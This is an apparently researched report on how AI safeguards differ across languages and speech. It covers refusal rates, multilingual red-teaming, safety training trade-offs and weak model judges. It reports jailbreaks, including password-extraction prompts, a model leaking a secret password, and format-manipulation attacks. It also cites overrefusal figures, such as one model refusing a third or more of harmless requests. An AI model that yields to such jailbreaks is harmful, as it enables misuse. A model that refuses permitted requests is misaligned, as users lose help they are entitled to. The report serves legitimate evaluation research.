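Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, asked whether a model that answers a harmful request has failed to detect the harm. They tested three open models from 2024 in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with plentiful text, such as English, Polish and Japanese, but 43.9% in six with little, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. In those six languages, the models also refused 9.8% of harmless requests.

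A language model turns each request into long lists of numbers before it answers. Aziz and colleagues averaged these lists separately for harmful and harmless requests in the ten major languages. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction and used each request's position along it as a harmfulness score. In most of the 23 languages, a harmful request picked at random scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages than in the major ones, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses. Artificially raising the scores made the models refuse more often.

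Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, are more pessimistic about safeguards in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took a set of English questions that a chatbot should not answer, translated it with Google Translate and had native speakers correct the translations. Alongside each literal translation, the speakers wrote a second version with the same harmful intent, worded as people in their communities would ask it.

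Oppong and colleagues measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests survives in the other language:

*retained share = (English difference · other language's difference) ÷ (English difference · English difference) × 100*

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. A share of 100% means harmful requests in the other language push the model towards refusal as strongly as English ones do. A share of 0% means they don't push it towards refusal, and a negative share means they push it slightly away from it. The table gives the share for literal translations first, then for local wording.

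| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% / 27.7% | −7.4% / −7.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 5.8% / 4.9% | 3.7% / 2.4% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Amharic | −7.4% / −7.6% | 2.1% / 1.9% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −1.6% / −3.7% | −0.6% / −2.9% | 1.0% / −2.2% |

Only Swahili in Llama keeps more than a tenth of the English signal. Local wording lowers the share in Twi and Hausa for all three models, but by at most about three percentage points, so in these small models the language itself matters far more than the wording. The models' estimated chance of opening with a standard refusal was also about 1% for both versions. That estimate misses refusals phrased in less common ways, and Oppong and colleagues give no comparable figure for English requests.

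The two papers' findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. A model can score harmful Twi requests only slightly higher than harmless ones and still rank most of them correctly, provided scores vary little within each group. The negative shares are harder to reconcile, because they imply that harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average, and Aziz and colleagues found no such reversal in Llama or Qwen2.5 for Swahili or Amharic. The two teams used different questions. Aziz and colleagues also averaged over ten languages and looked for the layer of each model where the direction affected refusals most, while Oppong and colleagues used only English and reported the same layer for every model. Aziz and colleagues' method is the better test of whether a model detects the harm at all.

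*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones does weaken in lower-resource languages when the harmless ones closely resemble harmful ones. Models therefore probably notice blatant harm in many languages but are less reliable on borderline requests. All of this evidence about models' internals comes from open models, since researchers can't look inside GPT or Claude.

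### Models that are less safe in English

In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4's safeguards failed 79% of the time in low-resource languages, compared with less than 1% in English. That result is still widely cited but no longer holds for the leading models.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Each model ran at up to four randomness settings, which made 61 combinations of model and setting. Each combination answered every request ten times, producing 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and its verdicts matched those of two human reviewers 93% to 97% of the time.

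A plain failure rate mixes several causes, so they borrowed a method that exam designers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question:

*chance of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])*

- θ is how safe the model is overall, and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in this language.
- β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language for all models and requests.
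- τ is any difficulty left over for this request in this language.
- α is how sharply the request separates safe models from unsafe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model has θ = 2 and a request has β = 0 and α = 1. In English, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the chance of a safe answer is 88%. If γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.7 in Javanese, the chance falls to 73%. A plain failure rate would show the drop, but not that most of it came from τ, the term specific to this request.

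Failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 of xAI's Grok and all four of DeepSeek's. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the Bengali, but only 2.2% of its answers overall were misunderstandings. The count of 22 is less impressive than it seems, because it includes several settings of the same model and probably covers only six or seven models.

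With open models, too, translating harmful requests can raise or lower compliance. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models in up to 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of 200 harmful English requests but with 13.7% of the translated versions. Llama-3.3-70B complied with 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation. A developer who tests only in English could therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's safety in other languages.

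Zhang and colleagues also tested whether bad translations of the requests explain the differences. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, though a few bad translations mattered, such as one that turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it. The requests with the largest τ tended to concern physical crimes such as theft or weapons offences. Among 30 perfectly translated requests that were still unusually hard, native speakers found 12 with a cultural mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution. Some of the 315 requests were also harmless, and a model that graded all of them put 45 at the harmless end of the scale, so every failure rate on this test is slightly inaccurate.

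The three lowest-resource languages in this test each have at least tens of millions of speakers, so the results provide little evidence about how well safeguards work in Twi or Wolof, let alone in languages with 10,000 speakers.

### What speech adds

In a hotline that turns speech into text, the safeguards check the transcript, so transcription errors affect them. A filter for Fulani would have to work from sentences in which more than a third of the words may be wrong. A model that processes speech directly avoids this problem, but its developers did most of its safety training on text.

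Few developers check how well that training carries over. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found safety evaluations for 11. Only three models had an evaluation that covered a language other than English.

Savoldi and colleagues then tested eight models using real voices in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Volunteers read harmful statements or stereotypes aloud and typed a short question about each one. The researchers also ran versions with the harmful words in writing. GPT-5.5 graded the responses and separately recorded whether the model had understood the request.

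Across all models, 5.1% of responses were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other four languages, all of which have plentiful data. The open models caused most of the gap. Overall, GPT-realtime-2 gave unsafe responses 1.1% of the time and Google's two Gemini models 2.6% and 3.1%, while the open model Voxtral reached 21.9%. But 9.9% of the time, GPT-realtime-2 misunderstood the request and gave a harmless response, an accidental protection like that of the garbled answers in African languages. Most of the open models were also less safe when a request included audio than when it was all text, even if the harmful words were the same. So part of the weakness comes from how these models handle audio, and better speech recognition alone would not remove it.

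Accent affected safeguards less than language did. RedVox (Savoldi and colleagues) compared native and non-native speakers of English and found a negligible or statistically insignificant difference in five of the eight models. The biggest difference was in GPT-realtime-2, which misunderstood non-native speakers more often. Earlier work by Roh and colleagues (2025) found strong accent effects, but it used synthetic voices, which may exaggerate accents. The RedVox comparison involved few speakers, some of them researchers who speak English well, so it can't rule out larger effects for a Kenyan farmer on a poor phone line.

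Sometimes the only sign of danger is in the voice. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) gives the example of a child who asks a voice assistant how to replace a ceiling light bulb. Speech models could in principle detect that a speaker is a child or is crying, or that someone else is listening in, but a model that receives only a transcript could not.

### What ordinary speakers lose

Weak safeguards also affect people who mean no harm. Lemofouet and colleagues report a case in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

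A person in crisis may get no useful help even in English. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm, written by clinicians and crisis counsellors who also set out what a good response should contain. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out a step that the clinicians considered necessary, such as naming the right crisis service. The best model did so in 15.9%. Models would probably do worse in other languages. To help a Chichewa speaker in Malawi, where an American hotline number is useless, a model has to recognise the crisis in Chichewa and then know of a local service that answers in that language, if one exists.

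Refusals can also be in the wrong language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) finds that GPT-OSS-20B, the safest of the open models it tested, almost always refuses with the same English sentence, whatever language the user writes in. Someone who reads no English can't tell whether the chatbot has refused, broken down or answered her question.

GPT-OSS-20B also refuses many harmless requests. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, it complied with at most 0.5% of harmful translated requests but refused 32% to 45% of requests written to be harmless. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels, so the true share of needless refusals is lower. On one of the two sets of requests, Qwen3.5-27B was about as safe as GPT-OSS-20B and refused only 3.5% of the harmless requests, but it refused 17% on the other set.

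It is less clear that needless refusals are worse outside English. *TukaBench* (2026) found that models often refused close to half of harmless requests, both in English and in the six African languages it tested. In the African languages, models also gave more answers that missed the point, which help the user no more than a refusal would.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tested whether safeguards make chatbots less helpful in some languages than in others. It compared four models with versions of the same models that lacked the safeguards, using harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English and five Asian and Middle Eastern languages. A model judge picked the more helpful answer of each pair. In most of the languages other than English, the judge preferred the version without safeguards more often than it did in English, so safety training had reduced helpfulness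 more for those users. Many of them also got less protection from it. Refusals explained only part of the lost helpfulness. Even when both versions answered, the one with safeguards tended to give fewer practical details and cover less of the topic.

Qwen3 was an exception: its safeguards placed little burden on speakers of several other languages because they rarely took effect in those languages. Yoon and colleagues checked their method by training a small Qwen3 model with and without English safety data. They again found the largest burden in English. The check supports their method, but it reproduces the Qwen3 exception rather than the main result.

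Needless refusals matter for a hotline because nearly all callers are honest. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 questions a day come from people who want to do harm. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest stops 9 harmful questions and about 200 ordinary ones. If the filter knows the language poorly and blocks 30% of harmless questions, it still stops 9 harmful ones but also blocks about 3,000 ordinary ones. Farmers and mothers are especially likely to be wrongly refused, since many of their questions are about poison, doses and bleeding. In the earlier invented example, the non-reader with easier access gained 30. If a filter refused 30% of her questions at random, her gain would fall to 21.

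### Training models in more languages

Safety training in more languages is the most direct remedy, and it works. Neuwinger and colleagues built a set of more than a million machine-made requests in 44 languages. They trained four small open models to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, then rewarded them for better responses. The table gives results before and after both steps. The first two measures come from tests in up to 60 languages, and the last is a test of school mathematics.

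| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Safety also improved in languages that were not in the training data, by nearly as much as in those that were. But mathematics scores fell by 7 to 16 points, and Olmo made seven times as many needless refusals. Weaker calculation is a real loss for a farmer who asks how much to pour into a sprayer. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the ordinary training material they mixed in was partly to blame, so a better mixture might reduce these side effects.

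Translated English examples are a poor substitute for local ones. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a filter for Singapore that got worse when its developers simply added translated data. They also report that fine-tuning a model on a new language can weaken its safeguards even when the new material is harmless. Small teams that adapt an open model, as the developers of the Tajik models did, should therefore retest its refusals in both the new language and the old ones.

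Teams that can't afford large-scale training have cheaper options. Azime and colleagues trained a filter that did about as well as some models up to 30 times its size. It has 270 million parameters, small enough for a service with little computing power. *CREST* (2025) describes a filter trained on 13 major languages to cover 100, by grouping similar languages together. Aziz and colleagues did no further training and only adjusted the harmfulness score that triggers a refusal, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. In the six low-resource languages, the model then refused harmful requests at a rate 54.5 percentage points higher than harmless ones, compared with 33.6 for the better of two existing methods. Adjusting the score requires access to the model's internals, so a hotline that rents GPT or Claude can't do it.

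### Translating before filtering

A service can translate a user's question into English and check it with an English filter. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bell and colleagues, which found that this method detected abusive language better than multilingual filters did in most low-resource languages.

Azime and colleagues wrote the AfriGuard requests in English first, so the English scores suggest roughly what a model could achieve with a perfect translation. The safety score would rise from 68.5 to 87.5 for Gemma 4 31B, but by only two points for GPT-5.6 Luna. Translation therefore gives the most help to weaker models, which are the ones a service with little money would use.

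Real translations are worse than that. The software that turned a question about mushrooms into one about mosquitoes could as easily turn a threat into nonsense or a harmless question into an alarming one. Insults and coded words that only local people understand are most likely to get lost. Suppose an English filter catches 90% of harmful questions and the translation keeps the harmful meaning 85% of the time. Together they catch about 77%, so a filter in the local language would have to catch at least that many to be worth building.

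Filtering adds less delay to hotlines that use pivot translation, because they already have the question and the answer in English. A service whose model answers directly in Swahili would have to translate both into English for the filter, and the farm-advice teams already struggled to reply within five seconds. The service could check the question while the model writes, but it would have to either hold back the answer until all of it is checked, or check and release it a sentence at a time and risk stopping halfway through.

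### Limiting a service to one subject

A developer can decide in advance what a service may talk about, as Farm Vaidya did with farming advice, instead of trying to recognise every kind of harm in Telugu. FormBharo goes further by only letting callers fill in a form. If a restricted service answers only from approved material, it is of little use to a fraudster or would-be attacker, even one who gets round its refusals.

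The service still has to work out whether a question is about farming, and software can get this wrong in a low-resource language. But these mistakes do less harm. If the service wrongly accepts a question about something else, it finds nothing relevant in its library of farming manuals and can tell the user that.

Limiting a service to one subject makes it less useful. A service limited to farming would have turned away 93% of the questions that GSMA analysed from Ask Viamo Anything in Zambia, and it would not have helped the Rwandan households who asked about a quarrel or a coughing child. A hotline could combine several limited services behind one number, such as farming, health and school, but its operator would have to maintain a vetted library for each.

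Limiting a service to one subject also does not prevent errors within that subject, such as KrishokBondhu's doubtful fertiliser dose. Desperate callers do not keep to the subject either. A farmer whose crop has failed may tell the farm line that he wants to die, and a service that replies that it can only discuss crops has failed him as badly as any model in the DistressBench test. Every limited service therefore needs at least a reliable way to recognise such calls in the caller's own language and pass them to a person.

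## How safety is tested outside English text

To learn whether a farm hotline recognises a desperate caller in Telugu, its developers have to test it in Telugu. Most safety tests consist of written English prompts and rules for grading the responses. Translating the prompts is the obvious way to cover another language, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can go wrong. It describes a Singapore-led exercise in which government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from eight countries and the EU tested two open models in ten languages. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, and they present the scores as indicative.

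### Choosing languages and translating prompts

The ten languages were English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes wanted a mix of languages with plentiful and scarce data, but they needed fluent speakers on their staff. That staffing requirement is sensible, but it tends to leave out the languages that need testing most. Swahili was the only African language, and Kenya was the only African participant.

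The 699 English prompts came from three existing sets. Of the prompts, 251 are jailbreaking attempts, which try to make the model ignore its instructions, for example by asking for a password it should keep secret. Another 148 concern privacy, and there are 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property.

Translating all 699 prompts into nine languages would produce 6,291, which fits the "over 6,000" that Vij and colleagues report. But the Canadian reviewers report using only 148 prompts in Cantonese and 248 in Farsi, so the number tested and checked was probably below 5,300. The missing prompts include the jailbreaks, where the models did worst. In Japan's results, reviewers accepted 92.5% of one model's responses to 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property, but 33% of the jailbreaks succeeded. The combined acceptability rate is about 83%, so a model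 can look about ten points safer in a language tested without jailbreaks. Vij and colleagues note that they may have left the incomplete languages out of the overall figures.

Translators had instructions to leave names, computer code and ciphers unchanged, and to keep technical terms in English unless they knew the official equivalent. This makes the versions easier to compare, but it produces prompts that mix two languages, and the mixture may be the cause of a poor response. The Farsi reviewer added that the prompts were in formal Farsi, whereas people may write to a chatbot informally.

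Small translation choices completely changed some results. One English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin* ("copy"), which sounds innocent. In another, the translator changed the English word "Hello" to "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because it isn't an English word. Neither result is strong evidence of how safe the model is in Malay.

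The law can also vary by place. For one prompt, supplying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* counts as a copyright violation, but the copyright expired in 2016 in Canada, where the Cantonese reviewer judged the responses.

In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how often machine translation introduces errors into safety-test prompts. In samples of 500 prompts per language, a language model's plain translations had errors in 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay ones. They then had a model check each translation for accuracy, local fit and whether the harmful intent had survived, and rewrite the poor ones. This cut the error rates to 12% for Bengali and 3% for Malay.

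The alternative is text originally written in the language. Ning and colleagues collected posts from forums and social media, then picked out the harmful ones with two filters, one of them Llama Guard 3. This probably weakens the collection, because Llama Guard tended to miss harm in African languages in the AfriGuard tests. If it does the same in Bengali, it will drop some of the local insults and coded threats that native text is meant to supply.

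In a challenge run by Singapore, more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. Such a challenge is harder to score than a fixed list of prompts because each participant tries something different.

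### Running the models

Singapore tested the two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in all ten languages on Moonshot, an open-source testing tool. Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests, to see whether a different computing setup changed the results. Vij and colleagues call the models Model A and Model B without revealing which is which. Developers usually give a model its standing instructions separately from what the user types, but the testers put both into one message. This may have made jailbreaking easier than it would be in a finished product, because the model had to distinguish the instructions from the user's text.

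The testers ran each prompt once in most languages. Three runs in English and two in Japanese gave similar results overall, which suggests the averages are fairly stable. But a single run can't show how often a model would give a dangerous response to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran every request ten times.

The models often responded in a different language from the prompt. One responded to Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and in Mandarin 42% of the time. The other used English only 3% of the time, but otherwise responded mostly in Mandarin or a mixture of Mandarin and Cantonese. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. In Japan's test, some models answered the 400 crime, privacy and property prompts in English 62% of the time.

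When the model answers a Telugu request in English, the test measures whether it understood the request and responded safely. This helps in assessing misuse, because someone trying to misuse the model can translate the response. But for an honest user who reads only Telugu, a safe English response is no more useful than no response, and the acceptability rate doesn't show whether the user could read it.

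### What model judges miss

To save time, the testers had a third model do the first grading of 699 responses from each of two models in ten languages. Native speakers then reviewed the grades and made the final decisions. A response was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable or encourage harm.

The model judge and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Farsi, 8.3% of the French, 6.7% of the Korean, and 5% or less in each of the other four languages. The order doesn't follow the amount of data, since Japanese has far more than Swahili, so some of the variation must come from how strict the reviewers were. Japan's team points out that the reviewers could see the judge's verdict before giving their own. This probably made them agree with it more often.

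Most disagreements between the judge and the reviewer arose when a model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. One prompt asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage. The judge accepted the answer as factual and noted the warning, while the reviewer rejected it for helping. In a French test, a model refused to reveal the password but then said it was not "Delta012", which was the actual password, and the judge decided that the model had kept the secret.

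An overall disagreement rate is a poor measure of how many harmful responses a judge misses. Japan's team published the full counts for the 400 prompts outside the jailbreaking set:

| Japanese responses | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to reviewers | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Of these, passed by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptability rate, reviewers | 79.8% | 92.5% |
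| Acceptability rate, judge alone | 89.8% | 97.3% |

The judge disagreed with the reviewers in only 59 of 800 cases (7.4%), but in all 59 it approved a response the reviewers had found unacceptable. It therefore missed more than half of the 111 unacceptable responses. Because most responses were acceptable, a judge that approved everything would still have agreed with the reviewers 86% of the time.

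An agreement rate isn't enough to assess the judges in newer studies either. Zhang and colleagues' judge, which matched human reviewers at least 93% of the time, is a much stronger model than the one Singapore could use in early 2025 and may well catch most harmful responses. But if the tested model failed 5% of the time, a judge that labelled every response safe could still reach 95% agreement.

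Correcting for the judge's misses requires human grades for the same model as well as the same language, so using the judge saves much less work. The judge caught 51% of the first model's unacceptable responses, so doubling its count gives about the right number. Doubling its count for the second model gives 22 instead of 30.

Judges also had trouble recognising refusals. In Farsi, the judge detected a refusal only when it came at the start, but the models usually gave an explanation first. In Swahili, it did not count a response that opened with *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. Vij and colleagues suggest that models avoid blunt refusals in Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean because speakers would find them rude. A lower refusal rate in these languages may therefore partly reflect politeness.

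Human grades also have problems. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. Reviewers of the Telugu and Farsi tests worked alone. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an earlier summary of the same exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, recommends more detailed grading rules to reduce this subjectivity. It also reports that the automated scores looked fairly similar across languages until people checked them.

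The acceptability rate can also count nonsense as safe. AfriGuard avoids this problem by scoring language quality separately. When a Telugu prompt asked whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological father, the model produced a confused passage about Antarctica and the film industry, in which the Telugu reviewer found little meaning. During the exercise, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for cases like this. The reviewer argued that the safest response to most of the Telugu prompts was for the model to respond that it didn't understand them, which it almost never did.

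### What the scores showed

Averaged over the languages, reviewers accepted 85.1% of Model A's responses and 73.7% of Model B's. Both models mostly did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results. This gap is small compared with the one Yong, Menghini and Bach found in GPT-4 in 2023, though the two tests used different prompts, and some of the responses accepted here were nonsense.

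The gap was wider for jailbreaking. At least one of the models resisted only about half of the attempts in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. The Korean team looked at 127 attempts for which the English and Korean responses differed. Of these, 98 succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English. The type of attack could matter more than the language. In French, both models resisted more than 90% of attempts that disguised a forbidden word, but only about 20% of attempts to manipulate the format of the output.

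Models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages. English was about 8 points below the best other language for Model A and 14 points below for Model B. Comparing English with the best of nine languages exaggerates the gap, since chance alone could put the best of nine equally safe languages up to about five points ahead on 148 prompts, but chance is unlikely to explain a 14-point gap. The English responses often gave a warning and then useful details, such as how to look up the approximate location of an internet address. Models may give fewer details in other languages because they are less fluent in them. The Telugu team found a different pattern, in which a model refused to discuss a named schoolgirl's exam results when asked in Telugu but requested more information about her when asked in English.

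Both models date from 2024, and the institutes had finished testing by February 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the chatbots people use at the end of 2026. The lessons about method remain more relevant.

One of these lessons is to report each language separately. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, recalculated an older test of ten languages to show what an average can hide. Higher scores mean safer responses:

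| Model | Average | Lowest score | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2022) | 85.6 | 62.6 | Bengali |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 70.1 | Japanese |
| Llama 2 | 77.5 | 63.5 | Hindi |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 | Bengali |

ChatGPT has the best average across languages, but PaLM-2's lowest score is higher than ChatGPT's. Yong and colleagues recommend publishing both measures. But a developer can raise a model's lowest score by leaving out the hardest languages. Llama 2 has no scores for Arabic or Bengali, the two languages in which Vicuna did worst apart from Hindi. Lowest scores are only comparable between models tested in the same languages.

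### Which languages the tests cover

Yong and colleagues also counted how much safety research deals with languages other than English. They collected nearly 300 papers from the main language technology conferences between 2020 and 2024, and discarded the 28% that were not about safety. Papers on English alone outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Smaller languages usually appeared in papers that covered many languages. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in one paper, which covered about 30. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

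The survey covers only one group of conferences and searched for the words "safe" and "safety", so it misses some work. It also ends before AfriGuard, RedVox and most of the other research on why safeguards weaken in other languages. The larger tests available by late 2026 look like this:

| Test | Languages | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Joint exercise | Ten, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu | Text |
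| LinguaSafe | Twelve, including Bengali, Malay and Hungarian | Text |
| AILuminate | English, French and Chinese, with five Asian languages planned | Text and images |
| AfriGuard | Ten African languages | Text |
| RedVox | English, French, German, Italian and Spanish | Speech and text |
| Voice of India | Indian languages and dialects | Speech, text and documents |

LinguaSafe contains 45,000 entries and rates how severe each one is. Its results show that the amount of data in a language is an unreliable guide to safety. On a scale where lower is safer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date, scored 13.95 in English, 5.93 in Thai and 28.27 in Hungarian, although Ning and colleagues class Thai and Hungarian as equally well supplied with data.

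The Frontier Model Forum reports that AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 areas of harm and will add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. AILuminate provided most of the joint exercise's prompts on crime, privacy and property. Voice of India is the closest of the six to what a voice hotline needs. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) reports that AI4Bharat, a research group at the university IIT Madras, and the company Josh Talks AI launched it in August. They plan to test speech, language models, document reading, safety, cultural fit and reasoning about Indian law. It is not yet clear whether they will test safety through speech or separately from it.

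The tests that use speech include no African languages, and nearly all the languages in the text-only tests have millions of speakers. The Forum says tests usually cover 10 to 20 of more than 7,000 languages. None of the tests cover languages with a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of reachable people, where cheap translation makes the most difference to fraudsters.

### What companies publish about their own models

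Developers describe a new model's safety in a report released with it, called a system card or model card. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading chatbots with such reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but as of early 2025 only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026) reports that in Google's automated tests, the new model produced 5.4 percentage points more policy violations across several languages than its predecessor, while its score on the main text test improved by 0.4 points. The card calls the change in other languages a slight regression. It gives neither the starting rate nor the languages, so a reader can't tell whether violations rose from 1% to 6.4% or from 20% to 25.4%. The single figure could also hide a much larger rise in one language. If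 Google had tested ten languages equally and nine hadn't changed, a 5.4-point rise overall would mean a 54-point rise in the tenth.

Google says people reviewed the violations and found that the great majority were false alarms or not serious. This is reassuring about the responses that the automated judge flagged, but reviewing them can only lower the count. In Japan's test, all the judge's errors on acceptability were harmful responses that it let through. To find such responses, Google's reviewers would also have to read a sample of those that passed.

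The model accepts audio, but the card's table of automated safety tests has no row for speech. Google publishes separate cards for its voice models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate)* (2026) reports that the speech translation model can struggle with accents, similar languages and rapid switches between languages, all of which are common in Kenyan phone calls. For the conversational model Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, testers converted a benchmark's text prompts to audio (Google DeepMind, 2026). This is inexpensive and makes the scores comparable with the text version, but the clips are much cleaner than audio from a real call.

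Outside researchers have filled in some of the missing detail for several companies. Zhang and colleagues published failure rates by language, and the RedVox team did the same for speech. Independent figures are also useful because companies make mistakes in their own tests. In September, OpenAI (2026) corrected the results of a health test in its card for GPT-6 Astra after finding that it had set up the test wrongly.

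### Testing dangerous capabilities in other languages

The tests so far mostly check whether a model refuses harmful requests. Companies also test, mostly in English, whether a model can give serious help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks. In its July 2026 brief, the Forum argues that English tests can miss safeguard failures in other languages, as well as knowledge from technical literature in, say, Russian or Chinese that English questions don't bring out.

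The second possibility is more speculative. Models carry much of what they learn from one language to another, so a thorough English test probably gives a fair idea of the most a model can do. This should be especially true of computer attacks, where the target is software. Anthropic's listed tests for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 include one built around the Firefox browser, which is the same program whatever language the attacker speaks. The institutes tried Japanese and Korean versions of cyber tests in early 2025, but their summary includes no scores.

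Uplift is a different matter, because it depends on the person as well as the model. The Forum says testers need to establish what someone could achieve in that language without the model, using the web searches and reference works available there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people answer a set of difficult technical questions:

| Who takes the test | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
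|---|---|---|---|
| English reader | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Hausa reader, compared with the English reader's baseline | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Hausa reader who searches only in Hausa | 10% | 45% | 35 points |
| Hausa reader who searches with free translation software | 30% | 45% | 15 points |

The model is worse in Hausa in every case, but it may make more difference there. The second row applies to someone who also reads English well, and the last probably applies to most people with a smartphone. The third row would apply to a person with no other source, but such a person is unlikely to have a laboratory either. The Boston biology trial can't show which row matters, because all its participants had to read English.

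Building such tests is expensive because each language requires people who are fluent in it and also know the chemistry or biology. Export controls may limit who can see the questions, and every translator or translation service that handles them could leak them. A model may also do well on the Hausa version of a test because its training data included the English questions and answers, and this can go unnoticed.

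The Forum suggests dividing languages into three tiers:

- **Full testing** of capabilities in a set of high-priority languages. Developers would choose them by number of speakers, presence of people likely to do harm, variety of language families and scripts, and available data.
- **Basic testing** of capabilities in additional languages.
- **A minimum level of safety** for low-resource languages, with research to improve on it.

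For jailbreaking, the brief calls for broader language coverage, because an attacker can use a language that hardly anyone uses with the model. This exception is right, and it also covers much of what matters to ordinary speakers, since a refusal that works in Chichewa protects against local abuse too. But the brief bases its tiers on the threat from attackers and favours languages with more available data. A farmer who speaks Gikuyu would be in the third tier, where coverage depends on the meaning of "minimum", which the brief doesn't define. A wrong pesticide dose wouldn't count as a failure in any tier, because the brief concerns weapons and cyberattacks.

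Governments and companies had already acknowledged the problem. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, recognise a need for better multilingual capabilities and for tests in under-represented languages and cultures, according to the Forum's summary. This is weaker than a promise to cover a set number of languages by a set date, and compliance is hard to check. In July, the Forum still listed four tasks as unfinished: setting baselines for each language, finding experts to write and grade the questions, agreeing on what to publish, and renewing the tests regularly. Google's September card gave one figure for all languages, which suggests that little had changed for readers. As a modest next step, each developer could publish the rates for every language it tests, along with the number of prompts and how often people disagreed with the judge. It already has most of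 these figures.

### What a test for a caller who cannot read would measure

Nearly all these tests imagine a user who types well and wants something harmful. A woman who phones a hotline in Chichewa to ask about a pesticide faces different risks. Several of the failures that would hurt her would pass, or never come up, in a test like the joint exercise:

| What happens on the call | How a text safety test would treat it | What it means for her |
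|---|---|---|
| The reply is confused but harmless | Often acceptable | She may take it for advice |
| The reply is in English | Acceptable if safe | She gets no answer |
| A warning comes first, then a dangerous step | A model judge often passes it | She may remember only the step |
| The software mishears the dose in her question | Not tested | She may pour the wrong amount |
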